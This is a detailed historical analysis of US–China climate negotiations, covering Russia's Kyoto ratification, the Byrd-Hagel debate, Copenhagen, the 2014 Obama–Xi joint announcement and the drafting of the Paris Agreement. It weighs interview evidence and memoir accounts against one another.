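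Without the United States, the other Annex I Parties' share of 1990 carbon dioxide emissions was 8.9 percentage points above the 55 percent needed for the Protocol to enter into force. Russia's share was 17.4 percent, so the Protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified. Japan's share was slightly too small to block the Protocol alone until Australia also refused to ratify, which cut the margin to 6.8 points. Japan ratified in June 2002, leaving Russia as the remaining obstacle.

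Russia already had a generous deal. Kyoto limited its emissions to their 1990 level, but the collapse of Soviet industry had since cut them by roughly a third. Russia could sell the difference to countries that were short of permits. The American withdrawal gave Russia more power over the treaty, but it also gave Russia less reason to join, because the United States would probably have been the largest buyer of permits.

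Russia used that power. At the Marrakesh conference in November 2001, the other parties nearly doubled the credit Russia could claim for managing its forests, from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. The increase equaled about 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide annually, or 2.4 percent of Russia's 1990 emissions. In May 2004 the EU agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that this would help Russia's ratification of Kyoto. The forest credit is the clearer case of a concession made to get Russia to join, because the EU and Russia had been negotiating over trade for years and had other reasons to settle. Still, few observers thought the timing of the trade deal was accidental.

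Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November 2004, and the Protocol took effect 90 days later, on 16 February 2005. A Norwegian interviewee told Hovi and colleagues that Europe's decision to go on without the Americans had been "a big surprise". The threshold for entry into force had kept the United States from blocking the Protocol alone, but it allowed Russia to do so once the United States had withdrawn.

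### Whether Byrd-Hagel kept the United States out

The Senate voted 95–0 against a treaty like Kyoto, but the vote was not binding, and Clinton signed the treaty anyway. If the vote kept the United States out, it did so by convincing him that submitting the treaty to the Senate was hopeless.

There is good evidence that Clinton was convinced the Senate would reject Kyoto, but less evidence that he needed the Byrd-Hagel Resolution to convince him. Senators from coal, oil, manufacturing and farm states had reasons to oppose limits on carbon regardless of the July 1997 vote, and 34 of them would have been enough to block ratification. Without the resolution, Clinton would have known less precisely how much opposition there was, but he would have faced the same two-thirds rule and many of the same senators.

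Hovi and colleagues argue that Clinton would have had to change the minds of at least 67 senators. That number is slightly too high even on their own reasoning, because five senators did not vote on the Byrd-Hagel Resolution, so 62 converts could in principle have been enough. Their argument also treats every vote for the resolution as a vote against Kyoto, which the debate does not support. Kerry and Lieberman, for example, read its condition loosely and wanted a treaty. Still, nobody has shown where 67 votes for the Protocol as written would have come from.

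They studied a different question, why governments produced a treaty that the US Senate had already warned it would reject. This is puzzling under a standard theory of negotiation, the *two-level game*, which assumes that negotiators bargain abroad with their legislatures in mind, and so consider only agreements that every legislature will approve. The researchers interviewed nine Germans, eight Norwegians and nine Americans, including members of the Kyoto delegations, former White House officials and outside observers. Most interviews took place in 2008. Each person first gave an unprompted account, then heard three explanations read aloud and commented on them.

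- Other delegations thought the Senate was bluffing, or that a president could overrule it.
- European governments preferred an ambitious treaty without the United States to a weak one with it.
- The Clinton administration had already given up on the Senate and wanted a treaty that made it look climate-friendly.

The last of these explanations received the most support and the harshest criticism. The bluff explanation had the second most support, and the European one had far less. Several Germans admitted that Europeans had misjudged how American ratification works. One recalled delegates reasoning that parliaments pass resolutions all the time and governments ignore them. Interviewees who objected to the European explanation pointed out that the EU had conceded emissions trading and much else to keep the Americans in.

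The evidence on Clinton's motives is mixed. One American interviewee said that Clinton "was not even thinking about sending the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate". Others said that he and Gore cared about the climate, that the White House spent years courting industry and the public, and that the administration was still seeking a weaker, ratifiable version at The Hague in 2000. The researchers also argue that if Clinton had wanted to blame Republicans for killing the treaty, the obvious course was to submit it and make them vote. Much of the American support for this explanation was for the milder claim that Clinton wanted to take a climate-friendly stand, not for the claim that he thought this would do him no harm.

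The study relies on 26 people's memories of events a decade old, so it cannot settle what Clinton intended. None of them came from China or any other developing country, so the study provides little evidence about why the demand for participation failed. More importantly for the claim about Byrd-Hagel, all three explanations take the Senate's opposition as given and concern why negotiators went ahead despite it. The interviews therefore can't separate the effect of the resolution from that of the two-thirds rule.

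Bush's election only partly explains why the United States never joined Kyoto. It accounts for the open rejection of the treaty in 2001 and the end of attempts to repair it. But when Bush took office, the United States had signed the treaty 26 months earlier, and the Senate had still not voted on it. Gore would have needed the same 67 senators, and one American interviewee recalled that Gore's staff had advised him not to campaign on Kyoto because it was so contested. As president, he would probably have kept the signature and continued to seek commitments from developing countries, which would have mattered for diplomacy but would not have made the United States a party.

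Cost is harder to separate from the other reasons for rejecting Kyoto, because it was one of the Senate's two tests and much of why senators cared about China. Bush's refusal to regulate power plants suggests that cost alone was enough for him to reject the treaty. For senators such as Byrd, a Chinese commitment might have made the cost acceptable.

On this evidence, the United States stayed out of Kyoto mainly because ratification required two-thirds of the Senate and senators opposed the treaty's terms. Ratification would have been unlikely even without the Byrd-Hagel vote. The resolution made the senators' opposition public before the talks ended, and it probably hardened the American position. The United States had earlier proposed that all countries accept limits by 2005, but it later refused to be bound until some developing countries participated. The resolution also gave Bush a justification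 for rejecting the treaty.

### Each government's reason to wait

In *Remarks on Global Climate Change*, delivered on 11 June 2001 before his first presidential visit to Europe, Bush accepted that the United States was the largest emitter and had a responsibility to reduce its emissions. He said that China, the second-largest emitter, "was entirely exempted from the requirements of the Kyoto Protocol". He promised research, new technology and cooperation with developing countries, but no binding limit on emissions.

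Bush's decision did not change China's argument. Since Berlin, China and its partners had held that the rich countries as a group must act before anyone asked developing countries for new commitments. The American withdrawal gave them their best example yet, because the largest emitter in Annex I now had no binding target. In its first national climate programme, published in June 2007, the Chinese government again called on developed countries to take the lead in cutting emissions. It had little reason to offer more, because Kyoto set no limit on China's emissions and Chinese companies could earn money under the protocol's *clean development mechanism* by selling credits for projects that reduced emissions.

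The American and Chinese conditions conflicted. The Senate wanted both countries to have commitments in the same period, while China wanted the rich countries to go first. No timetable could satisfy both, so even if each government had trusted the other to keep its word, one of them would still have had to change what it was asking for.

Other holdouts joined the Protocol in the meantime. By December 2007 it had 175 parties, and its Annex I members accounted for 61.6 percent of the group's 1990 emissions, according to the encyclopedia article *Kyoto Protocol*. Nearly every Annex I country except the United States and Australia had joined, and Australia ratified that month. When the first commitment period began in January 2008, neither the United States nor China, the world's two largest emitters, had a binding limit under the treaty.

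## From Copenhagen to the joint announcement, 2009–2014

Governments started work on a successor to Kyoto before its first commitment period had begun. At a conference in Bali in December 2007, they gave themselves two years to negotiate an agreement in which the United States would take part and the large developing countries would do more. Todd Stern, who had worked on Kyoto in the Clinton White House, became the Obama administration's climate envoy in early 2009, with ten months of those talks left. In U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast's *Todd Stern* (2019), an interview about his dealings with China, he says Kyoto's limits covered about a quarter of world emissions.

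In the last months of the Bush administration, senior Republicans and Democrats had already made two trips to China for secret talks on joint climate action, according to a Guardian report carried by the Taipei Times (2009). The talks produced a draft memorandum in March 2009, but the two governments did not sign it.

### Two pledges and no treaty

Each government published a pledge shortly before the Copenhagen conference of December 2009. The United States offered to cut its emissions to about 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020. China offered to cut its carbon intensity by 40 to 45 percent over the same period and to get about 15 percent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2020. Even with a 45 percent cut in intensity, China's emissions would double if its economy grew by 9 percent a year over those 15 years, because the economy would end up 3.6 times as large (3.64 × 0.55 =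 2.0).

The White House announced its pledge for the Copenhagen conference on 25 November and the Chinese government followed on the 26th, more than a week before the conference opened, and the conference nearly collapsed anyway. The dates do not support Wang and Bland's claim, in *Four lessons from 30 years of US-China climate cooperation*, that the two countries coordinated their pledges on the same day in Copenhagen and thereby saved the summit.

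The two sides were deadlocked over legal form. As Stern describes it, developing countries would not accept legally binding commitments, and the United States would not accept them unless developing countries did. The Danish hosts saw in the autumn that this ruled out a treaty, and proposed that countries make political commitments first and keep working on a binding agreement afterwards. China, India, Brazil and South Africa opposed even the promise of a later binding agreement. Stern explains in his memoir, *Landing the Paris Climate Agreement*, that they feared ending up bound by it themselves. Rupert Darwall quotes this explanation in RealClearWire's *Stern’s Climate Lesson for the Trump Administration* (2024), a review that praises Stern's diplomacy but attacks the agreement it produced.

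### The quarrel over outside checking

American negotiators also wanted other countries to be able to review what developing countries reported about their emissions and policies. Many developing countries had no objection, according to Stern, but China insisted on reporting its own results with no outside review. Review mattered because a government that makes its own effort depend on another's needs some way to find out what the other is doing. An intensity target is hard to check from abroad because it depends on two sets of national statistics, one for emissions and one for economic output.

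The conference went badly from the first week. Someone leaked a draft that the Danes had shown to a few dozen governments, and countries that had not seen it were furious. Developing countries then stayed away from the small meetings in which the Danes hoped to repair the damage. On Thursday 17 December, a day before the scheduled end, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton announced that the United States would support raising $100 billion a year by 2020 for developing countries. At eleven that night, the Danes brought together leaders from 30 to 35 countries. China's premier, Wen Jiabao, was in Copenhagen but sent an official in his place.

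Obama joined the leaders on Friday morning, and by the afternoon he wanted to deal with Wen directly. His staff had trouble finding Wen. Obama heard that he was in a conference room, walked in unannounced, and found him with the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa. They argued for 45 minutes to an hour over two points, and by Stern's account China gave way on both. Developing countries would still write their own reports, but these would go through "international consultations and analysis". They would also submit their pledges formally to the UN climate body instead of only announcing them at home.

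Xie Zhenhua, the senior planning official who led China's climate negotiators, was furious. Stern, quoted by EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, described him as red in the face and shouting in Chinese. When Obama asked what Xie was saying, Wen replied that it was "not important."

This was a real but limited concession. It established that other governments could question China's figures, but it gave foreign inspectors no right to enter Chinese power stations and attached no penalty to missed targets. Nearly all the detail comes from Stern, an interested party. He credits Wen with choosing to lead, but we can only guess at Wen's reasons.

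The leaders' bargain became the Copenhagen Accord, a political document of two and a half pages. UN climate conferences decide by consensus, so a handful of Latin American governments were able to block the full conference from adopting it. The conference instead "took note" of the Accord, which acknowledged it without making it a UN decision. At Cancún a year later, the parties wrote its main elements into formal decisions, against Chinese resistance, according to Darwall's summary of the memoir.

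Much of the press blamed China for the failure to get a treaty. One of China's lead negotiators had suggested that Stern was "ignorant" and lacking in "common sense", according to Legal Planet's *China and the Paris Agreement* (2015). Xie and Stern got on better than this implies. When Xie told him in 2009 that China could not agree to halve emissions by 2050, Stern said he would not press the point, and Xie cited the exchange for years as a sign of how well they worked together.

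### Durban and "applicable to all Parties"

At the 2011 Durban conference, the parties opened negotiations on a new agreement, to be ready by 2015. It would be a protocol, another legal instrument or "an agreed outcome with legal force", and it would be "applicable to all Parties". That last phrase reversed the exemption in the Berlin Mandate. Countries could still have different duties, and "legal force" could apply to a duty to report while each country chose its own target. American officials wanted roughly this design, with self-set targets and regular reporting and review (The Foreign Service Journal, 2017). China had accepted that the next agreement would cover it, on terms still to be settled.

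### Refrigerants first

John Kerry, who had taken part in the Byrd-Hagel debate, became Secretary of State in early 2013. That April he went to Beijing, and the two governments set up a Climate Change Working Group for practical projects in areas such as heavy vehicles, electricity grids, carbon capture and emissions data. An annual meeting of senior officials from both countries gave the group a deadline to have something to announce.

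In June, Obama and Xi Jinping, China's new president, met at Sunnylands, an estate in California. Stern and Xie had started negotiating a short understanding in Beijing and continued by phone for a couple of weeks before the meeting. The understanding dealt with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which are used in air conditioners. Industry had adopted HFCs because they don't damage the ozone layer, but they turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The presidents agreed to work towards phasing them down through the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and confirmed this at a summit in St Petersburg in September.

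HFCs were easier to negotiate over than carbon dioxide, which comes from burning the fuels that run an entire economy. The Montreal Protocol's original rules, unlike Kyoto's, gave developing countries much the same duties as rich ones after a ten-year delay, so the difference between the two groups was temporary. American and Chinese negotiators could use that treaty without first settling their dispute over Annex I.

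### Nine months of secret talks

In January 2014 Kerry asked Stern what they should do next with China. One of Stern's staff suggested that the two presidents announce their targets for the 2015 agreement together when Obama went to Beijing that November for an Asia-Pacific summit. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China, as leader of the developing countries' bloc, would want to "walk down the aisle" with the United States.

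He raised the proposed joint announcement with Xie in February, shortly before Kerry put it to Xi in Beijing. In the *U.S.-China Joint Statement on Climate Change* (2014), issued on 15 February, the governments publicly agreed to share information about their plans for limiting emissions after 2020, but they kept the proposed announcement secret.

The Chinese leaders were interested but in no hurry. The journalist Jeff Goodell wrote the fullest account of the months that followed. He accompanied the American delegation to Beijing that summer and later interviewed Stern and John Podesta, Obama's chief adviser on climate. Goodell reports in *How a deal was sealed* that Obama wrote to Xi in March about several subjects, including a climate agreement. Podesta paraphrased that passage as "This could be meaningful, if we both make serious post-2020 contributions." Obama raised the proposal again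 when he met Xi in The Hague later that month. Xi was noncommittal, according to unnamed officials cited in a report published by The Irrawaddy.

In June the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed the Clean Power Plan, a rule to cut carbon emissions from power stations to 30 percent below 2005 levels by 2030. Congress was not going to pass climate legislation, so the rule was the administration's best evidence that it could deliver emissions cuts. At the annual talks in Beijing a few weeks later, Chinese officials said that a joint deal might be possible, but not until 2015. Stern still did not know what kind of target China was considering, and wondered aloud to Goodell whether it would be a cap on carbon, a cap on coal or a quota for renewable energy.

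In early September, Obama sent a second letter, two pages long and focused on the November visit. Xi then did not attend a UN climate summit in New York, which some observers took as a bad sign. But his vice-premier, Zhang Gaoli, attended and asked to see Obama, and told him that Xi had decided to go ahead.

The two sides exchanged numbers only in the last week of October. China offered to stop the growth of its carbon dioxide emissions around 2030. "We wanted sooner than 2030," Podesta told Goodell, but the Chinese replied that the Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership body, had already approved the date. The United States offered to cut its emissions by 26 to 28 percent from 2005 levels by 2025.

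Once the dates were fixed, negotiators spent the final week on the wording and on what China would make public. The Americans knew that a 2030 peak alone would look like permission to pollute for 16 years. Chinese officials had mentioned an internal goal of getting 20 percent of China's energy from non-fossil sources by 2030, and the Americans pressed them to publish it. The day before the summit, the Chinese agreed. They also agreed to say that China would try to peak early. In return, the text would preserve the distinction between the duties of developed and developing countries.

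Xie, by contrast, told the Chinese magazine Caixin that each country had set its target independently and that the targets were not subject to negotiation, according to *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change* (2015), a digest of Chinese commentary. His account conflicts with Podesta's less than it seems to, since Podesta asked for an earlier peak and failed to get it, and there is no sign that China bargained over the American percentage. The two sides did negotiate the announcement. Stern recalls that each side had to be "adequately comfortable" with the other's target before its president would stand beside it, and Podesta told Obama on the way to Beijing that there was still no deal.

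Up to 11 November, then, appearing at the press conference was mutually conditional, because each government could refuse if the other's offer was too weak.

### China's own reasons

Xie told Caixin that pressure at home counted for more than foreign demands. He pointed first to an economic model that he considered unsustainable and too reliant on natural resources. A climate target would help to force reforms that the government already wanted, at some cost in growth. He also pointed to smog, which had made it impossible for city-dwellers to ignore the state of the environment. Goodell cites a study that linked air pollution to 1.2 million premature deaths in China in 2010. Max Baucus, who had spoken in the Senate debate of 1997 and was now US ambassador in Beijing, told Goodell that China's leaders would face a "social revolt" if they did not deal with the pollution.

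Smog explains only part of the target. Filters on a coal-fired power station can remove much of the soot and sulphur but not the carbon dioxide, so a government worried about dirty air could have cleaned its coal plants and kept building them. Only burning less coal reduces both smog and carbon dioxide emissions, and the 20 percent energy goal favoured that approach.

Energy security is less prominent in these accounts. Wind, solar and nuclear power would reduce a country's need for imported fuel, and the two governments listed energy security in the announcement among the benefits of climate action. But it was not one of the two pressures Xie named.

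China also gained diplomatically. Experts at the National Centre for Climate Strategy, a Chinese government research body, thought the general direction of cooperation mattered more than "data and precise dates". They saw American acceptance of common but differentiated responsibilities as a huge gain. Tang Xinhua, a researcher at Tsinghua University, called climate cooperation the basis of a new type of great-power relations, a phrase Xi had promoted since Sunnylands.

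If China's motives were mainly domestic, American diplomacy probably had little effect on the year China chose for its emissions to peak, and more on when and how it committed itself. Governments were due to submit targets for the 2015 agreement anyway, and the Chinese had first told Podesta to wait. The American proposal brought China's announcement forward by some months and added a published energy goal. The Clean Power Plan may have mattered too, since Chinese leaders had reason to doubt any American promise after Kyoto, but only the Americans have testified to its effect.

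### The text of 12 November

Only the third of the eight paragraphs in the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) contains targets. In it, the presidents set out their "respective post-2020 actions". The United States "intends to achieve" an emissions cut of 26 to 28 percent below its 2005 level in 2025 and "to make best efforts" to reach 28 percent. China "intends to achieve" a peak in carbon dioxide emissions "around 2030", with best efforts to peak early, and "intends to increase" the non-fossil share of its primary energy to "around 20%" by 2030. Both countries intend to raise their ambition over time.

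"Intends" is the language of plans. A government that intends something and fails has broken no legal obligation. The sentences about the two countries also stand side by side with no "if" or "provided that" between them. Write *U* for the American target and *C* for the Chinese one. What the presidents announced was

*U* and *C*,

whereas targets that depended on each other would read

*U* if, and only if, *C*.

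If China abandoned its emissions peak, nothing in the text would release the United States from its emissions cut, but the United States would need no release because the cut was not legally binding. The two countries were using *parallel pledges*, targets that two states set for themselves and announce together, with neither legally dependent on the other. The nearest thing to a matched obligation was a small one, equal funding commitments to a carbon storage project in China, according to the White House fact sheet *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*.

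The targets also differ in kind, since the American one sets a level for net greenhouse gas emissions, while the Chinese one covers only carbon dioxide and sets a date for the peak but no level. If China's emissions grew by 1 percent a year until 2030, they would peak 17 percent above the 2014 level; at 3 percent a year they would peak 60 percent above it. Either result would meet the target. Xie drew attention to the word "around", which he defended as realistic, and said that China would try to peak sooner. He also called the commitments legally binding because they would go into China's next two five-year plans. That would make them binding inside China but would not create an obligation to the United States.

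The political link was stronger than the legal one. By announcing their targets side by side, Obama and Xi "tied the two sides' fortunes together", Stern writes in a passage that Darwall quotes. Each risked looking foolish if the other's target came to nothing. They also resolved to work together over the next year on obstacles to a global agreement, and some of their wording on differentiated duties went into the Paris text. But Obama had a little over two years left in office, and the risk of embarrassment would do little to bind a successor who had not made the promise.

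Parallel pledges got the two countries past the question of who should go first. The Senate had wanted commitments from both in the same period, and China had wanted the rich countries to lead. In Beijing both governments made commitments on the same day, which answered the complaint that China was exempt. The United States would cut its emissions by 2025 while China's could grow until about 2030, so the rich country still led. Each government could tell its public that its principle had survived. The title also allowed for this, as the copy printed in China Daily's *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan* (2014) is headed "China-US Joint Announcement", with China first.

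### Did China promise nothing for 16 years?

Mitch McConnell, who had backed Byrd-Hagel in 1997 and was about to become Senate majority leader, called the deal an "unrealistic plan", according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *U.S., China unveil climate change pact* (2014). Other conservatives attacked it as one-sided, arguing that the United States had promised costly cuts while China had agreed to do essentially nothing until 2030. The columnist Charles Krauthammer compared it to the sale of Manhattan for $24.

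The way to test this is to compare each target with what the country was already on course to do.

| Target | Point of comparison | What the target adds |
|---|---|---|
| US: 26–28% below 2005 by 2025 | Average cut of 1.2% a year, 2005–2020 | Cuts of 2.3–2.8% a year, 2020–2025 |
| China: CO2 peak around 2030 | Peak in 2040 without special measures | A peak about ten years sooner |
| China: CO2 peak around 2030 | Chinese think-tank estimates of 2025–2035 | Little or nothing |
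| China: about 20% non-fossil energy by 2030 | About 15% by 2020, pledged in 2009 | Five more percentage points in ten years |

The American figures come from the White House and are arithmetically correct. If emissions are at 83 percent of the 2005 level in 2020, they must fall by 2.3 to 2.8 percent a year to reach 72 to 74 percent in 2025. But this assumes that the United States would meet its 2020 goal. If emissions had fallen only 12 percent from the 2005 level by 2020, they would have had to fall by 3.4 to 3.9 percent a year after that.

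The White House described the target as achievable under existing *law*, a weaker claim than saying that existing *policy* would achieve it. Meeting the target depended on the Clean Power Plan, then only a proposal, and on further executive actions that Obama might take. *The United States and China's New Climate Change Commitments* (Echeverría and Gass 2014) cites an estimate that coal-fired energy use would have to fall by 75 percent by 2025, much more than the draft plan called for.

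China's energy goal is the best answer to the critics. The White House estimated that meeting it would take 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity by 2030, more than the capacity of all China's coal-fired plants at the time. That is 50 to 63 gigawatts a year for 16 years, and the total is far too much to build in the last month. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator, made the same point to Goodell by imagining Chinese leaders waking up on New Year's Eve in 2029 and building it all in one night.

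It is unclear whether the new goal required more than China already planned. Non-fossil sources supplied about a tenth of China's energy in 2013, so reaching the existing goal of 15 percent by 2020 meant gaining about 0.7 percentage points a year. Going from 15 to 20 percent over the next decade meant gaining 0.5 points a year. The share could therefore rise more slowly after 2020, although each point would take more construction as total energy use grew. Echeverría and Gass report that Tao Wang of the Carnegie-Tsinghua Center in Beijing thought the new goal went little further than "business as usual".

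How ambitious the 2030 peak was depends on the baseline. Xie said that Chinese think-tanks had put the peak anywhere from 2025 to 2035, or as late as 2040 if the government took no special measures. A 2030 peak was a real commitment compared with the 2040 projection, but it was in the middle of the 2025–2035 range. Echeverría and Gass also cite modelling by MIT and Tsinghua University in which a carbon tax of $38 a ton produced a peak by 2030 at 17 percent above then-current emissions. That meant growth of about 1 percent a year, after emissions had roughly doubled in the previous decade. In that model, China would need a substantial carbon price to slow emissions growth long before 2030. Echeverría and Gass suggest that the study may have influenced the government's choice of date, but they don't claim to know.

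The Obama administration's own forecast helped the critics. The White House said in its fact sheet that it expected China's emissions to peak *before* 2030 because of the country's economic reforms, its plans to reduce air pollution and Xi's energy policy. If that was right, China could meet the target by doing what it already intended to do.

So the critics who said "nothing for 16 years" were wrong about construction and probably wrong about the growth of emissions. They were right that China had promised no cut before 2030 and no limit on how high its emissions could peak. The American pledge went further beyond existing policies than China's did. But the critics left out that American emissions per person were still more than twice China's.

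Neither pledge was enough to meet the 2°C limit on warming that the presidents had cited. Jennifer Morgan of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, welcomed the announcement but urged both countries to aim for the upper end of their ranges and go further. According to the institute's analysis, China's emissions would have to peak before 2030 to avoid the worst effects of warming (WRI (2014)).

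### Front page and page two

The announcement led, or nearly led, every major American newspaper that W. Andrew Jack and Daniel Levine surveyed for Inside Energy & Environment, a law firm's blog. In China, the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, led with the presidents' talks in general and put the emissions targets in a separate story on page 2. *Beijing News*, which has a more liberal reputation, mentioned climate in a front-page subtitle but put the details on page 8.

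Jack and Levine attribute some of the difference to surprise. The talks had not leaked, and American editors had a secret negotiation to report in the week after Obama's party lost the Senate. The Chinese government often announces policy without warning, and detailed national targets are routine there. Jack and Levine thought the deal mattered in China mostly because it showed the country's standing beside the United States.

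Another reason may be that a front-page story about a target agreed with the Americans could have looked like surrender to foreign pressure. Caixin's journalists noted that most Chinese media had opposed such pressure on China to adopt tough climate goals. Mentioning China's own plan on page 2 avoided that impression. This is an inference from where the stories ran, and no editor has confirmed it.

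The announcement weakened an argument that opponents of climate policy in Washington had used since 1997. Whitehouse observed that they had always said the United States could not act because China was doing nothing. Now that China had a target, they objected that it was too easy. McConnell said he would use his new majority to attack the power-plant rules on which the American pledge depended. The Chinese government's climate experts expected Congress to make it hard for the administration to keep the pledge. David Victor, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Goodell that it was not yet clear whether this was "an Obama climate agreement or a US climate agreement".

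## The Paris text and the way around the Senate, 2015

A month after Obama and Xi announced their targets in Beijing, governments met in Lima to prepare for the Paris conference of December 2015. They disagreed over whether the new agreement should keep the division between Annex I and all other countries. The officials chairing the talks offered a draft, but many developing countries rejected it. Malaysia, speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that includes China, complained that the draft undermined common but differentiated responsibilities. On 14 December 2014 the conference promised an agreement that would reflect this principle "in light of different national circumstances".

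The United States had accepted the same wording in the Beijing announcement, as Raman and Bose (2014) pointed out in *‘Common but differentiated responsibilities’ principle restored in COP 20 decision*. They were reporting for Third World Network, which is sympathetic to the developing countries. The Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning think tank where Stern had once worked, said negotiators took the language from the announcement to get past a major obstacle.

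Both camps claimed the sentence as a win. Malaysia told the closing session that the principle had regained "its rightful place". Climate Home News reported that Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who would preside in Paris, called the wording "dramatic, new and very useful". The outlet interpreted the final phrase as a move away from dividing the world in two. The wording supports either reading. China could say that it had conceded nothing, because the principle comes from the 1992 convention. The United States could say that China's duties would grow with its economy, because a country's circumstances change, even though the 1992 list had not.

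### The September statement

Xi made a state visit to Washington in September 2015, and on the 25th the two presidents issued a longer text, the White House's *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). It repeated the Lima phrase and added that differentiation should appear "in relevant elements of the agreement in an appropriate manner". This suggested settling differentiation topic by topic, with separate arrangements for emissions, money and reporting, instead of using a single list for everything. The American fact sheet, the White House's *The United States and China Issue Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015), went a little further than the agreed text by describing an approach suited "to each individual element".

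The two governments also made promises about domestic policy, some of which matched. Both would finalise new fuel standards for heavy vehicles in 2016 and apply them from 2019. China would start a national emissions trading system in 2017 and set up a fund of 20 billion yuan (about $3.1 billion) for other developing countries. The United States had pledged a similar amount, $3 billion, to the UN's Green Climate Fund. China's own fund allowed it to act as a donor without joining the countries that the convention obliges to pay.

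Several phrases from the two bilateral texts reappear in the Paris Agreement, sometimes almost word for word. The UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016) contains the treaty's text.

| Subject | US–China text | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiation | "in light of different national circumstances" (2014) | "in the light of different national circumstances" (preamble, Articles 2.2, 4.3, 4.4 and 4.19) |
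| Purpose of reporting | "to build mutual trust and confidence and promote effective implementation" (2015) | Same words, with a second "to" (Article 13.1) |
| Who gets flexibility | "those developing countries that need it in light of their capacities" (2015) | "those developing country Parties that need it in the light of their capacities" (Article 13.2) |
| Donors outside the rich countries | "encourage such support by other countries willing to do so" (2015) | Other parties "are encouraged" to give support "voluntarily" (Article 9.2) |
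| Long-term plans | "mid-century strategies" (2015) | "long-term low greenhouse gas emission development strategies" (Article 4.19) |

The similarity does not prove that the treaty's drafters copied the presidents. American and Chinese negotiators were working on UN drafts throughout 2015 and may have put language from those drafts into the September statement. The evidence of copying is stronger for the first row, because observers at Lima traced the phrase to Beijing within days.

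The September wording also left the old dispute over outside verification unsettled. The Congressional Research Service's *New Climate Change Joint Announcement by China and the United States* noted that China had so far resisted reporting requirements comparable to those of rich countries. China now endorsed an "enhanced transparency system" in principle, but the rules had yet to be written.

### Plans from every country

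The Paris Agreement never mentions Annex I. It refers to "developed" and "developing" countries but neither lists nor defines them. In place of the old division, it requires every party to write its own climate plan, called a *nationally determined contribution* (NDC). Stern explained the choice in Brookings' *Unpacking the Paris Climate Conference* (2015), a public conversation held five days after the conference ended. He recalled that the United States, Japan and the European Union had bargained over one another's targets at Kyoto, but nearly 200 countries could not do that. Developing countries also produced about 65 percent of the world's emissions by 2015, which an agreement without them would have left uncovered.

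Because each country writes its own plan, commitments can differ as much as countries want. The United States could promise an absolute cut and China a peak, and neither had to agree that the other's type of target was appropriate. The general rules still make some distinctions between developed and developing countries. Under Article 4.4, developed countries should lead with absolute, economy-wide cuts, while developing countries should do more and move towards such targets "over time", with no date set.

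Countries could set themselves easy targets, so American negotiators wanted governments to publish their plans months before Paris, when other governments, journalists and research groups could still criticise them. The Lima draft had included a formal dialogue on the plans, to start in June 2015, but Malaysia reported with satisfaction that the final decision had largely dropped it, so criticism before Paris would be informal. After Paris, each party was to file a plan every five years, and each new plan was supposed to go beyond the last. The Paris decision asked countries with targets for 2025, such as the United States, to submit a new plan by 2020, and let countries with targets for 2030, such as China, either submit a new plan or update their existing one.

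Reporting is more uniform. Every party must regularly submit an inventory of its emissions and the information needed to track progress towards its target. Experts review the reports, and each party must then discuss its progress with the others. This went beyond the "international consultations and analysis" that China had reluctantly accepted in Copenhagen. But Article 13 also requires the system to be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive", and it gives flexibility to developing countries that need it, without settling who decides whether they do.

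### Which duties bind

Stern credits New Zealand with the legal design, a hybrid that makes procedures, but not targets, legally binding. In treaty language, "shall" usually creates a legal duty, while "should" expresses a recommendation. Under Article 4.2, each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive plans and "shall pursue" domestic measures aimed at achieving them, but it has no duty to achieve them. The drafters wrote that each plan "will" go further than the last, a word that reads more like an expectation than an order.

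If the United States filed a plan to cut emissions by 26 percent, adopted policies for it in good faith, and managed only 18 percent, it would not have broken any obligation. Refusing to file a plan at all would break one. It would face no penalty in either case, because the committee that oversees compliance must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

The drafters were similarly careful about money. The treaty binds developed countries, which "shall provide financial resources", but only "in continuation of their existing obligations under the Convention". The goal of $100 billion a year is in the conference's accompanying decision, not in the treaty. The decision also contains a sentence that rules out using the treaty's article on climate damage as a basis for liability or compensation. That sentence was added at American request, according to Raman and Chiew in *Paris Agreement adopted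 after last minute ‘technical corrections’*.

### "Shall" and "should"

The French hosts distributed the final draft at about 1.30 p.m. on Saturday 12 December. Reading it with his team, Stern found that under Article 4.4 developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead with economy-wide cuts, while the verb for developing countries was still "should". Kerry told the French that the United States could not support the agreement unless "shall" was changed.

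Lisa Friedman, who was in the hall for the news service ClimateWire, gives two reasons for this demand in *How the world solved the 'shall' crisis* (2015). The administration thought the mismatched verbs would restore the division between rich and poor countries that it had spent years trying to remove. More importantly, "shall" would make the rich countries' cuts legally binding and force Obama to send the agreement to a Republican-controlled Senate. "Should" made the sentence a nonbinding goal that a president could accept alone, according to *The last minute correction to Paris* (2015), a post on the legal blog Balkinization.

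The repair took about 90 minutes. American and French officials went round the hall to reassure other delegations, some of which began working out what they could get in return for agreeing. Kerry talked near the stage with Xie Zhenhua, Fabius and Stern. A little after seven, a clerk read out a list of typographical corrections that included this one, and Fabius declared the agreement adopted at 7.26. Nicaragua's delegate had raised his flag to speak before the adoption, but Fabius did not call on him.

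Stern maintains that "shall" was a mistake, because every previous draft had "should". Gurdial Singh Nijar of Malaysia, who spoke for the Like-Minded group, told Raman and Chiew that the French had read Article 4.4 aloud to his delegation that morning with "shall" in it. He said the group had accepted the text on that basis, and called the word a "super-red line". Tosi Mpanu Mpanu, lead envoy of the Democratic Republic of Congo, dismissed the typing-error story, saying "nobody's buying that", as quoted in Quartz's *A single word almost wrecked the landmark Paris climate-change agreement*.

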